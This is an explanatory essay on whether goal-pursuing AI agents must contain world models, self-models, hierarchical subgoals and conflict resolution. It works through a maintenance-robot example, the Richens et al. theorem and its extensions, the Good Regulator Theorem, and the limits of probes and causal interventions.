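# Do goal-pursuing AI systems need a model of themselves, layered subgoals and a way to settle conflicts between goals?

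## The features that are claimed, and what "need" can mean

A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses its actions to bring about some state of affairs and changes those actions when circumstances change. People and most animals qualify, as do, to varying degrees, chess programs, self-driving cars, and language models given tools and a task. Several authors hold that once such a system's goals become complicated enough, it must have a unified representation of its situation, a model of its own place in the world, and subgoals arranged in levels, with some means of settling conflicts between them. If they are right, engineers can use this list to decide what to build, and inspectors can use it to decide what to look for. If not, an inspector could find none of these features in a system that pursues complicated goals perfectly well.

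Psychologists distinguish a goal from a habit by changing the circumstances. They put water in a maze, let a rat learn the way with a little training, and then move the water. They take it as evidence of a goal if the rat stops running to the old spot, and of only a habit if it keeps going there. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) calls the capacity of goals to combine with new knowledge about the world "perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behavior".

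In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) traces the word "agent" through AI research from 1973 onwards and finds no settled meaning. Of two recent conference papers about agents, one uses the word for language models linked together to make medical decisions, and the other for systems that learn to play hide-and-seek. An example is therefore more helpful here than another definition.

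### The maintenance robot

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes a maintenance robot that has to deal with a faulty machine. The robot succeeds if it either repairs the machine itself, which means carrying out a fixed sequence of actions and getting the right result after each one, or finds an engineer and reports the fault.

The state is the situation at a given moment, including where the robot is, how far the repair has got and where the engineer is. The policy is the rule that maps the robot's goal and what it has observed to its next action. A neural network, a hand-written program or a very long printed table can implement a policy.

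A world model is information inside an agent from which one can predict what follows from each action in each situation. Richens and colleagues define it as an approximation, with a limit on its error, to the function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. A robot with an accurate floor plan and a dot marking the engineer has a representation of the state, but it has a world model only if it also holds the information that pressing the button brings the lift.

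Each repair step is a subgoal, a state the robot pursues because it leads to a further goal. Goal depth is the number of subgoals the robot must achieve to complete a goal. A ten-step repair has a depth of ten. Finding and alerting the engineer has a depth of one, however long the walk. The either-or goal has the depth of its deepest branch, which is also ten.

We can measure performance by regret, the fraction by which a robot's chance of success falls short of the best possible chance. Suppose that each of the ten steps works 95 times in 100 and that one failure ruins the repair. The whole repair then works about 60 percent of the time, since 0.95 to the tenth power is roughly 0.60. Suppose also that the robot would find the engineer 90 percent of the time, and that it can try only one of the two. A robot that always attempts the repair then has a regret of 1 − 0.60/0.90, or about a third.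 We can calculate regret without looking inside the robot, whereas all four of the claimed features are internal.

### Four claimed features

An integrated representation is a single internal description of the situation that all of an agent's goals and decisions can draw on. A robot without one might have a repair routine that tracks bolts, a search routine that tracks corridors, and a switch that hands control from one to the other. If the engineer walks past during the repair, the search routine is off and the repair routine has nowhere to record it. A robot with a shared description would record the engineer's presence once, and both the repair and the search could use that information.

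A self-in-world model is the part of a world model that stands for the agent itself. It comes in three grades:

1. Where the agent is. The robot's internal map includes the robot.
2. What its actions do. The robot holds the information that turning its wrench loosens the bolt.
3. How it will itself choose, err or be changed. The robot can predict that it will give up the search after ten minutes, that it tends to misread the seventh step of the repair, or that tonight's software update will alter how it does both.

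People who write about "self-models" often switch between these grades, which matters because the third is much more demanding than the other two. The function P(s′ | s, a) already covers what the robot's actions do, and it covers the robot's position if position is part of the state, but it doesn't cover which action the robot will pick. In the usual mathematical set-up, the agent is separate from its environment and only exchanges observations and actions with it. Work on embedded agency drops that assumption.

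Hierarchical abstraction arranges goals, actions or descriptions in levels, so that one item at a higher level stands for many at a lower one. "Repair the machine" may stand for ten steps, and one of those steps, "open the panel", may stand for forty motor commands. One common building block is the abstract action, a reusable routine that runs over many steps and has its own stopping condition. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward, it is called an option. For example, "walk to the end of the corridor" is an abstract action that stops when the system reaches the end.

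Competing subgoals are subgoals that are active at the same time and call for different actions, so something must determine which one prevails. For example, the robot must stay to open the panel but leave to reach the engineer. Richens and colleagues describe the sensible way to choose, which is to fetch the engineer if the repair is difficult and try the repair if the engineer is hard to find. But a crude rule such as "always try the repair first" also resolves the conflict, so an agent that gets past a conflict has given only weak evidence that it weighs its subgoals against each other.

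### Who claims what

A 2020 list from the AI safety literature divides goal-directedness into six traits. Self-awareness here means only that the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. Planning means considering a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones, and consequentialism means choosing among them by the value of their outcomes. Scale means sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future. Coherence means that the system is internally unified behind the one plan it judges best, and flexibility means that it adapts that plan as things change.

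Each of these is a matter of degree, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. A satnav that steers drivers around congestion is consequentialist in a very limited sense, and a sophisticated model of physics might not represent itself at all. Of the four features, the list covers self-in-world models in part, since self-awareness corresponds roughly to their first two grades. Coherence implies that something settles conflicts, but nothing on the list requires levels of subgoals. The list is meant as a starting point for analysis, not a complete account of agency, so it is weak support for claims about what an agent must have.

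Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) do use the word "must", nine times, in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*. They wanted to build a control system that could run for long periods without its designers, in surroundings that nobody could fully describe beforehand, and with too little memory and processing power to consider everything. They require such a system to handle goals and subgoals of differing priority, model its environment, and form abstractions that reduce the amount of knowledge a task takes. It must also model itself in its environment, so that it can predict its own reactions and whether they will succeed. This is the third grade of self-in-world model, and they require it for a practical reason. A system that runs short of computing time has to know how much computing time its own activities take before it can decide which to drop.

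Their architecture, AERA, gives an idea of what meeting these requirements involves. Its knowledge is made up of many small models, each linking a cause to an effect, such as "turn the key" to "the panel opens". When the cause occurs, the model predicts the effect. When the effect is a goal, the same model runs backwards and generates the cause as a subgoal; AERA has no separate component for planning. A scheduler ranks all the resulting jobs by urgency and estimated value, and so settles conflicts between goals by allocating processor time. AERA also records its own operation in its memory, in the same form as sensor input, and can build models of that record too.

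A prototype learned to hold a real-time dialogue with people by observing them, so a machine with these features can do something hard. But the prototype is no evidence about whether a machine without them would have failed. The features are design requirements for one architecture, and Nivel and colleagues didn't need them to be more than that.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead propose a scale on which regulators and developers could place AI systems. One of its four dimensions is goal complexity, which has six levels, from having no goal to generating one's own goals without limit. In the middle of this range, an agent breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly. One level higher, it must balance and sequence many subgoals to succeed, and some of these are difficult in themselves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel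 describe three layers into which a goal is broken down. For the robot, the strategic layer would hold "deal with the fault", the tactical layer "get the panel open", and the operational layer the movements of the arm.

They also raise a kind of conflict that the robot, as described so far, does not face. A drone on a search mission has to cover as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards. The robot can abandon the repair and still succeed by finding the engineer, but the drone has to trade off its three aims because it cannot abandon any of them.

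Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require agents to have mental states like those of people. Their levels grade what an agent can do, and "able to break down a complex goal" does not specify a mechanism. They call hierarchical planning one way to make sense of goal complexity, but do not call it necessary. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) comes closer to claiming that AI needs a particular internal structure. It argues that short-range prediction can work from low-level sensory detail, but long-range reasoning needs representations that discard irrelevant detail. It concludes only that general AI "may therefore require hierarchical world models".

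### Five senses of "need"

Much of the disagreement comes from the verb. "The robot needs a world model" can mean any of the following.

1. It is logically required: nothing without a world model could possibly pursue or achieve the goal.
2. Good performance forces it: any robot with low enough regret, on a broad enough set of goals, has one.
3. It is the cheapest way under limited computation: a robot could manage without one, but only with far more memory or processing.
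4. It is likely to arise in training: the learning methods that people actually use tend to produce one.
5. It is merely useful: a robot with one does better, or learns faster, than a similar robot without.

The easiest way to make a feature logically necessary is to include it in the definition, as Bent openly does. Under Bent's proposal, a system counts as an agent only if it keeps and updates some representation of the state of its environment, and that representation persists between interactions. This is a reasonable way to clarify terms, but we can't infer from it what a system without such a representation could accomplish.

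Unless a definition supplies them, logical requirements on a system's internal organisation are hard to establish, because a look-up table could produce the same behaviour. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, which is about when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure, describes a policy that is only a list of the next action for every possible sequence of observations. Such a list could match the behaviour of any policy that performs well, and it would have no levels, no planner and no component that represents the robot.

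The table may contain a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that one can recover a world model from the policy of any sufficiently capable agent, and a table is a policy. The information is spread over the rows, although no part of the table uses it. Their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a model, but leaves open whether the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. Many arguments about whether a system "has" a world model depend on whether the speaker means that the system contains the information or that it uses it.

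Selection theorems address the second sense of "need". They prove that any system that performs well enough on a given set of tasks must have a certain internal structure. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) motivates these theorems by noting that classical results show an optimal controller can be built around a world model, but not that a controller built another way would do worse. The paper's theorems aim to close that gap, but the structure they require depends on the tasks, since no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between situations its goals never test. If a robot's tasks never take it to the basement, its performance can't show whether it has a model of the basement. Easy tasks require very little internal structure. In a maze without loops, for example, an agent can always reach the exit by following the left-hand wall, without a map.

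The look-up table is impractical because of its size. With a single yes-or-no observation at each step, a table for thirty steps needs more than a billion rows for the last step alone. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* proposes a cap on the length of a policy's description, which would exclude such tables and leave more compact policies. The hope is that these would have agent structure, but the post offers this as a research programme and has no theorem yet. A compact policy also need not be sophisticated, since the wall-following rule is shorter than any planner.

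Training does not always find the design that uses the fewest resources. The essay that lists the six traits argues that goal-directedness is a set of capabilities that arise only if training selects for them, so a system could become very good at answering questions without it. The essay concedes that training in complex, open-ended environments would select for them. The second sense of "need" is also relevant here, because if good performance requires a feature, any training run that achieves it has produced that feature. But it is a large assumption that the feature is required, and another that the run will perform well.

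Usefulness is the weakest sense of "need" and probably the best supported. Richens and colleagues list several benefits of an explicit world model, including learning from less data and transferring more readily to new tasks. Because such features are useful, developers often supply them through a scaffold, the software around a model that provides tools, memory, plans and calls to further copies of the model. If the scaffold keeps a nested to-do list in a file, the whole system has levels of subgoals, whether or not the model inside it has any. Whether a feature is required, whether it arises in training and whether the scaffold supplies it are therefore separate questions.

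One working robot without the feature refutes the claim that the feature is logically required. If the robot performs well enough, it also refutes the claim that performance forces the feature. It does not refute the other three claims. Finding the feature in a hundred trained networks would not show that another network must have it.

### Structured tasks and structured agents

An agent need not have the same structure as its task, though it is easy to assume that it does. Making tea involves steps that can be divided into smaller steps, but the agent making it may not have a separate component for each. *Everyday robotic action* (de Kleijn, Kachergis and Hommel, 2014) notes that many authors have inferred that a hierarchy controls human action because human action can be described as a hierarchy.

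Botvinick and Plaut (2002) built a counterexample in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*. Earlier models of coffee-making had a unit for the whole task, units below it for subtasks such as adding sugar, and units for simple actions at the bottom. Botvinick and Plaut instead trained a recurrent neural network, whose internal activity at each step feeds into the next, to choose each action based on what was in front of it. They gave it no units for subtasks, but it still learned to make coffee and handled complicated constraints on the order of the steps. When they slightly degraded its internal activity, it made mistakes like those of distracted people.

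They also had a good argument against the hierarchical models. A waiter makes coffee every morning for three customers, who take no sugar, one scoop and two scoops. If the model has a single unit for adding sugar, it cannot vary the amount by customer, and if it has several, it fails to capture that these are all versions of the same routine. A network in which the routines overlap avoids both problems.

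Cooper and Shallice (2006) disagreed in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*. They compared the network with their own hierarchical model, ran additional simulations, and concluded that explicit representations of goals, organised in levels and with causal influence, are required to explain flexible behaviour. The two sides are partly discussing different situations, because Botvinick and Plaut made their claim about routine action, and flexibility matters most when the routine breaks down. "Required" here also means required to explain how humans behave, which is a sixth sense of the word, and a machine could make coffee in some other way.

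The network shows that a system can perform a task with levels without having a separate part for each level. The network may still have had information about those levels. Its coffee-making behavior alone could not have revealed this, but Botvinick and Plaut report that its internal activity encoded context at several time-scales at once, within a single distributed pattern.

### Probes and causal interventions

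Researchers have two main ways to look inside a network. One is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from the network's internal activity. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings. To probe the robot, researchers would record its network's activity on many occasions, note each time whether the engineer was in the workshop, and train the classifier to tell the two cases apart. If the classifier succeeds on occasions it has not seen before, the activity carries the information, but the robot may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, has a section on this and other limits of probes. Richens and colleagues add that, because a probe is trained on labelled examples, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe, or in the two combined.

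A causal intervention changes a network's internal activity to test whether its behaviour changes as predicted. For example, a researcher could record the activity in the robot's network when the engineer is in the workshop, copy part of it into a run in which the engineer is away, and see whether the robot now heads for the workshop. If it does, that part of the activity influences the robot's choice.

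The two methods can disagree in both directions. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image-recognition network to count black shapes on a grid, then copied activity between runs on images with different numbers of shapes. In the middle layers, copying activity at the location of a shape could flip the network's answer from one to two, although probes could barely read the count there. In the final layers, probes read the count from the same locations with over 90 percent accuracy, but copying the activity changed nothing. This was one small network on artificial images, but *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a different set-up. Direct intervention showed that many of the internal features on which probes relied most reflected the behaviour but did not cause it.

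A successful probe alone supports only the claim that the information is present. Interventions give better evidence that the system uses the information, but they also have limits. Huang and Chang point out that copying activity shows which parts matter to the answer but not what those parts carry, which could be the count itself or some intermediate signal. Richens and colleagues also suspect that inferring a world model from interventions is circular. To conclude that an agent has a world model because it responds sensibly when somebody edits its representations, one must assume that it acts competently under such edits, and on their account that nearly amounts to assuming a causal world model from the start. This is a serious objection to using an intervention to prove that a whole world model exists. It is a much weaker objection to the narrower finding that a particular pattern of activity,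 such as the one for "engineer in the workshop", steers a particular choice.

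## Proofs that capable agents must model their environment

Roboticists and control theorists argued about world models long before anyone could prove much about them. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so a robot that can look for the lift doesn't need to store its location. The robot acts, senses what has changed and acts again, and Brooks thought all intelligent behaviour could arise from such loops. Richens and colleagues grant that later work has largely supported this view. Model-free agents now handle a wide range of tasks and environments without being explicitly trained to predict the effects of their actions.

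### The Good Regulator Theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper whose title states the opposite view: "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that the paper has been cited more than 1,700 times and that people still dispute whether it proves its title's claim.

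It proves only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, which means it always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby count this policy as a model because it assigns an action to each state, but it may assign the same action to every state. Suppose a tank has an overflow pipe that keeps the water at one level as long as the tap is open. A regulator that always leaves the tap open does a perfect job, and by this standard it is a model of the tank. Richens and colleagues do not accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model, and they seem to be right.

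Artificial life researchers, who build simple lifelike systems in software and hardware, have made many that perform tasks with no apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a broader theorem that covers these systems, using a more sophisticated notion of a model based on how beliefs change with evidence. In this account, an outside observer imposes the model on the system, and the model may be trivial. The apparent counterexamples therefore fit the theorem, but having a model in this sense doesn't distinguish a system that plans from one as simple as an open tap.

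John Wentworth, who proposed selection theorems as a research programme, instead strengthened the conditions. In one of his versions, described in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, the regulator has only partial knowledge of the system. A stronger version, the Gooder Regulator Theorem, appears in his list of *some existing selection theorems*. There the regulator must store its observations before it learns which of many goals it will have to serve. If the goals are varied enough, it has to remember everything relevant that those observations revealed about the system. The newer theorems all depend on this variety, because a fixed habit can serve one goal very well but not a large set of goals that arrive later.

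### What Richens and colleagues prove

The main theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent always observes the current state completely. It also assumes that the probability of an action leading from one state to another never changes, and that the agent has at least two actions to choose from. Finally, it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions, so nothing the agent does is irreversible.

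The agent is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action. It is also competent, meaning that its regret is at most δ on every goal of depth n or less. The theorem requires no assumptions about how the agent was built or trained, or whether its preferences are rational.

Under these conditions, the policy alone determines an estimate of every transition probability. If the true probability is P, the error of the estimate is at most

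√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The following table works this out for a common transition and a rare one.

| True probability | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50 | 0.1 | about 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 500 | 0.1 | about 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 500 | 0.9 | about 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 0.1 | about 0.002 |

With a failure rate of 0.9, the agent may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, and we can still recover the probability 0.3 to within about 0.09. This requirement is stricter than it looks, because the agent must achieve that tenth on every goal up to 500 subgoals deep. If it always fails on even one of those goals, the guarantee no longer holds.

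For a rare transition, such as one that happens one time in a thousand, the error can be twice as large as the probability itself, so the agent may treat the event as impossible. The theorem therefore probably won't help much in learning about rare accidents from an agent's policy.

### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof works by offering the agent bets disguised as goals. Suppose that pressing a button brings the lift 30 percent of the time, and that we want to recover this number from the maintenance robot's policy. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

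- wave first, then press the button 20 times and have the lift come at most k times
- nod first, then press the button 20 times and have the lift come more than k times

The robot's first gesture commits it to one of the two. We can stop after recording it, because nobody has to carry out the 20 presses.

With k set to 5, the best possible chance of success is 0.42 after a wave and 0.58 after a nod, so a perfect robot nods. With k set to 6, the chances are 0.61 and 0.39, so it switches to waving, and 6 divided by 20 is 0.3. In general, a perfect agent switches at the median number of successes, which is never more than one away from the average number.

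A less competent robot may switch in the wrong place, but its failure rate limits how far off it can be. If δ is 0.1, it must still switch at exactly 6, since the wrong gesture at 5 or 6 would cut its chance of success by more than a quarter. If δ is 0.4, it can make the wrong gesture at 5 and 6 but not at 4 or 7. It therefore switches at 5, 6 or 7, which puts our estimate between 0.25 and 0.35. More presses would narrow the range. Each press involves two subgoals, pressing the button and getting the required result, and the opening gesture adds one more, so 20 presses make a goal of depth 41.

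Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole transition function. For the proof to work, the robot only has to be competent at about n of these either-or goals for each transition, not at every conceivable goal.

### One-step goals and a small experiment

Richens and colleagues' second theorem shows that this kind of argument fails for agents that care only about the next step. Even a perfect policy for one-step goals places no limit on any transition probability, because the agent needs to know only which action is best, not how good it is. If all actions have the same effects, for example, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices carry no information about them.

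Neither theorem applies to some ordinary goals, such as finding the engineer. This goal has a depth of one, and the main theorem applies only to greater depths. The result about one-step goals doesn't apply either, because the robot may need many steps. Under the theorem's assumptions, the robot needs no model for this goal. It can get from anywhere to anywhere and has no deadline, so if it wanders at random it will eventually find the engineer with probability 1, though this may take longer than a real employer would want.

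Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their extraction method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and gave them goals of increasing depth. The method used only the agents' choices. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents with the shallowest goals to 0.031 for the most experienced agents with deep goals. For the least experienced agents, deeper goals alone reduced the error only slightly, to 0.155 at a depth of 600.

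Encouragingly, the average error fell at about the predicted rate even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which voids the theorem's guarantee. But the agents were model-based, meaning that each learned an explicit model and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model that is known to be there, but not whether model-free agents have one. The errors are also hard to judge. Richens and colleagues describe them as averages over all combinations of state, action and outcome. The probabilities of an action's 20 outcomes add up to 1 and so average 0.05, so a model containing only zeros would have an average error of 0.05. If the errors were averaged this way, only agents with 5,000 or more steps of experience clearly did better than that.

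*World Models in Pieces* (2026) examines agents that, like real ones, are competent at some goals and not others. It proves that one can construct a false set of transition probabilities under which such an agent's policy would still meet the performance requirement, so the policy doesn't identify the true probabilities. Guarantees remain possible for particular transitions on which the agent is close to optimal. These are typically bottlenecks, such as the only door between the workshop and the corridor. The low errors in the experiment therefore apply only to those agents in that environment, and no theorem guarantees them.

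### Agents that choose at random

Many trained agents choose their actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to such agents, but only if δ is below one half. A robot that tosses a coin to decide between waving and nodding succeeds half the time on each of the lift goals. The best possible chance of success is at most 1, so its regret is at most one half, even though its choices contain no information about the lift.

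The guarantee of 0.09 in the table above, at a failure rate of 0.9, holds only if the agent is deterministic. An agent that makes random choices can have a failure rate considerably below 0.9 and still contain no model. For competent agents, allowing random choices weakens the guarantee only modestly. At a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 501, Cifuentes's bound for a probability of 0.3 is about 0.043, compared with 0.031 for a deterministic agent.

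Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Written out in full, the lift goal with 20 presses is a list of over a million permitted sequences of success and failure, whereas Cifuentes uses goals with just two. For example, the robot can choose between getting the lift on one press and having it fail to come on a given number of presses in a row. If the true probability that the lift comes on a press is 0.3, three failures in a row have a chance of 0.34 and four have a chance of 0.24. A perfect robot therefore prefers three failures to a single success, but a single success to four failures. From these two choices alone we can work out that the probability lies between 0.276 and 0.318. With deeper goals the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

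### Environments the agent can't fully observe

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn when it can't see the whole state of its environment, which almost all real robots can't. Cifuentes answers that the theorem still holds. Oddly, it holds even for a robot with no working sensors.

This is because Cifuentes keeps the goals in terms of true states, so the robot can achieve one without ever finding out. There is still no deadline, so after its opening gesture a blind robot can act optimally by moving and pressing things at random, which will eventually produce the 20 presses. It only needs to get the gesture right, and for that it needs the probability. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. If the goals concerned only what the robot observes, a blind robot could be optimal while knowing nothing about the transitions. Cifuentes leaves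 to future work the question of which transitions we could recover from agents with such goals.

Nayebi does define goals by what the agent observes. A test is a sequence of actions and a possible result, such as "switch on the power, and the green light comes on". The agent predicts whether the result will occur, somebody carries out the actions, and the agent succeeds if it was right. Regret now means the average shortfall over many situations and tests, so an agent can fail some of them badly and still have low regret. The agent may also choose at random.

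Low average regret limits how often the agent bets on the wrong side in tests whose odds aren't close to even. For example, if its average regret is 0.02 and in half of the tests the probability of the result is at least 0.25 away from 0.5, the agent can bet on the wrong side in at most 6 percent of those tests.

However, an agent can bet well without revealing its probabilities. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the same result has different probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.9, but the best bet is the same on every test. A tester can instead let the agent choose between betting on the result and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and then vary that chance. The chance at which the agent switches gives its probability. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that never chooses wrongly, the estimate is within 0.05.

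The two papers answer different versions of the question that Richens and colleagues left open. Cifuentes recovers the hidden transition probabilities, but uses goals that the agent may not know it has achieved. Nayebi uses goals that the agent can check, and recovers the agent's predictions about future observations rather than the hidden states, because different arrangements of hidden states can look the same from outside. These predictions are closer to what an engineer would want to know about a working robot. The result is also less surprising, because the tests measure predictions directly, and an agent that predicts well must have the information to do so. Whether a robot must make the same predictions to repair machines depends on how often repairs require them.

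Nayebi's use of averages also weakens the guarantee in fully observed environments. The error bound of Richens and colleagues approaches zero as goals get deeper. Nayebi's bound on the average error always exceeds the average regret, however deep the goals are, so for an agent with an average regret of 0.05, it can't guarantee an average error below 0.05.

### What an agent must remember

An agent needs memory when its current view isn't enough to decide what to do, and Nayebi calculates what the agent loses by forgetting. For example, the robot may or may not have already replaced the fuse behind a closed panel, and the panel looks the same either way. The probability that the machine will start is at least 0.75 if the robot has replaced the fuse and at most 0.25 if it hasn't.

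A robot whose memory is the same in both cases must bet the same way in both. Always betting that the machine will start is the better bet in one case and the worse bet in the other, and tossing a coin is no better on average. If the machine's chances of starting are exactly 0.75 in one case and 0.25 in the other, the robot wins half its bets, while one that remembered the fuse would win three quarters. Its regret therefore averages 1 − 0.50/0.75, or one third. If 20 percent of all cases involve this kind of confusion, the robot's average regret is at least 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.067.

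Nayebi's general formula for the minimum average regret is q × c/2, where q is the share of cases with a confusion and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). The margin γ is the distance of the probabilities from one half, here 0.25. We can also use the formula to infer a limit on q from the regret. If a robot's average regret is below 0.067, its memory confuses such histories in fewer than 20 percent of cases. This result is perhaps the easiest one here to apply to real systems, since it concerns particular distinctions and an average score that we can measure.

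In all these theorems the agent is told its goal, and researchers find out what it has learned by changing the goal and observing how its policy changes. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies an agent that isn't told its goal and has only its own stream of experience, so any information about which task or environment it faces has to be in its memory.

### Blocks of tasks, changing conditions and agreement between agents

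Nayebi derives three further results about memory, but they establish less than their names suggest. The first, which Nayebi calls informational modularity, applies when the tests fall into separate blocks, such as one about repairs and one about finding people. If average regret is low enough, the robot's memory must keep the important distinctions within each block. But a single pattern of activity could hold both sets of distinctions mixed together, so the result doesn't require a separate module for each block. The result is also weak for rare blocks. At an average regret of 0.01 and a margin of 0.25, the robot can confuse important distinctions in up to 10 percent of cases in a block that makes up 30 percent of the tests, and in up to 60 percent of cases in a block that makes up 5 percent.

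The result on regime tracking concerns hidden conditions that change which bet is right. If the robot works on both normal days and days with reduced power, and the two call for opposite confident answers to the same question, its memory must register which kind of day it is. Nayebi compares such a variable to an emotion because it lasts for some time and affects behaviour across many tasks, but he makes no claim about feelings. A robot that registers low power has remembered a fact about its circumstances. This does not require competing subgoals, since the robot answers one question at a time and no two of its subgoals need be active at once.

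The third result, on representational convergence, is that two agents with regret close to zero on the same tests have matching memories, meaning that we can translate the states of one into the states of the other. This assumes that neither memory contains distinctions that the tests don't require. Real networks presumably store a lot of information they don't need, and this extra information could differ freely between two networks. Even a perfect translation between memories wouldn't show how each agent uses its memory to produce actions.

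In the discussion, Nayebi goes further and predicts that increasingly capable systems will show "modular specialization" and "unified predictive representations". The theorems don't support the prediction about unity. They define memory as everything in the agent through which its history affects its choices, so a robot with two separate stores, one for bolts and one for corridors, counts as having a single memory. None of these proofs requires an agent to have an integrated representation that all its goals can draw on.

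### Look-up tables and the use of a model

A policy can encode a model that the agent never uses, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses one. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, nevertheless cite the theorem as an indication that a large enough network, trained on complex data from a structured environment, must in effect be "employing" a causal world model.

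Adlam and colleagues do have an independent argument against the objection that a look-up table could do the same job as a model. They consider someone who chooses each morning between walking to campus and taking the bus. A table covering every combination of weather, bus delays, timing and goals would be far too large, so a system that chooses well must represent general facts, for instance that rain makes walking worse. Given a new kind of goal, a system using a table could only guess from the nearest entries. They concede that the difference between consulting past cases and modelling the world is one of degree.

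The argument from size is convincing for rich environments, but it shows only that a model is the most compact solution, not that good performance requires the agent to use one. The argument also fails for the goals the proof relies on, because a small lookup table is enough for them. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With 20 attempts per goal, the table needs 21 opening moves for each combination, or about 42,000 in total. Another 400 entries could tell the agent which way to go from each state to reach each other state. This table would fit easily on a phone and fully meet the proof's requirements. It would contain the world model in the sense that we could calculate all 2,000 probabilities from its entries. But an agent using the table would do no planning and could not work out how to fix a machine.

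Filling in the table correctly still required information about all 2,000 probabilities. The theorem's most important consequence for engineers is probably that any method of training a general agent has to supply about as much information as learning an accurate model would require.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. For the agents and environments their theorem covers, they are right if "model-free" means that the agent can avoid learning how its environment works. But Brooks objected to explicit representations that a robot builds and consults, and the table has none. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that people now apply "world model" to anything from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. Under a definition this broad, Brooks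 could accept the theorem and still build the same robots.

### Environments and questions outside the proofs

The assumption that nothing is irreversible is important because the proofs have the agent return to the same state and try the same action repeatedly. A fuse that blows for good allows only one trial, and a machine that wears out has different probabilities on the hundredth trial than on the first. Richens and colleagues expect that agents in more realistic environments will find it even harder to generalise, which is plausible, but their theorem doesn't show it.

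The recovered model also leaves some questions open, such as whether a lift that came when the robot pressed the button would have come anyway. Nayebi describes two worlds that differ only on this kind of question. Adapted to the lift, the first is a world where a hidden coin toss decides whether the lift comes and the button does nothing, so the lift would have come anyway. In the second, pressing the button reverses the coin's result, so without the press the lift would not have come. In both worlds the lift comes half the time, whether or not the robot presses, so even a perfect record of success wouldn't show which world the robot is in.

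Transition probabilities also generally don't show which parts of the state affect each other within a single moment, such as whether a motor's temperature affects its noise or the reverse. An agent can therefore pursue any goal optimally in one environment without knowing this. But Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that adapts well to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Adapting to new environments thus requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

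### Where the subgoals are

The subgoals in these theorems are parts of the goal that the researcher writes down, so the theorems don't prove anything about levels of subgoals inside the agent. However deep the goal is, its subgoals form a flat sequence. In "press the button, get the lift, press the button again", for example, no higher-level item stands for several lower ones.

The agent also doesn't need anything that corresponds to the sequence. The robot achieves the lift goal of depth 41 by making its opening gesture and then following one rule, which is to go to the button and press it. It doesn't have to count the presses or divide the task into stages. Cifuentes's blind robot achieves goals of any depth by moving at random after its first action. Nayebi's results concern which histories a memory must distinguish, and a flat list of labels could do that as well as a hierarchy.

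The either-or goals come closer to competing subgoals. The robot can't both wave first and nod first, so it has to commit to one, and low regret means that it usually commits to the branch with the better chance of success. But the theorems assume this competence and derive what information it implies. They don't explain how the robot settles the conflict. With the table of 42,000 opening moves, the robot can settle it without comparing anything at the time, because every answer is already in the table.

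## Arguments that an agent must represent itself

In the theorems about world models, nothing in the environment can change the agent's policy. But a real maintenance robot's processor is in the workshop with it, so the robot could change its own policy by dropping a wrench on the processor. Several authors therefore argue that a real agent needs to model itself as well as its surroundings.

### Agents inside their world

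Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), contrast two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives in the real world, and no screen or controller separates her from it. She is smaller than the world, so she can't store a detailed model of all of it. She is also made of the same stuff as everything around her, so other things can damage or alter her, and she can study and improve herself.

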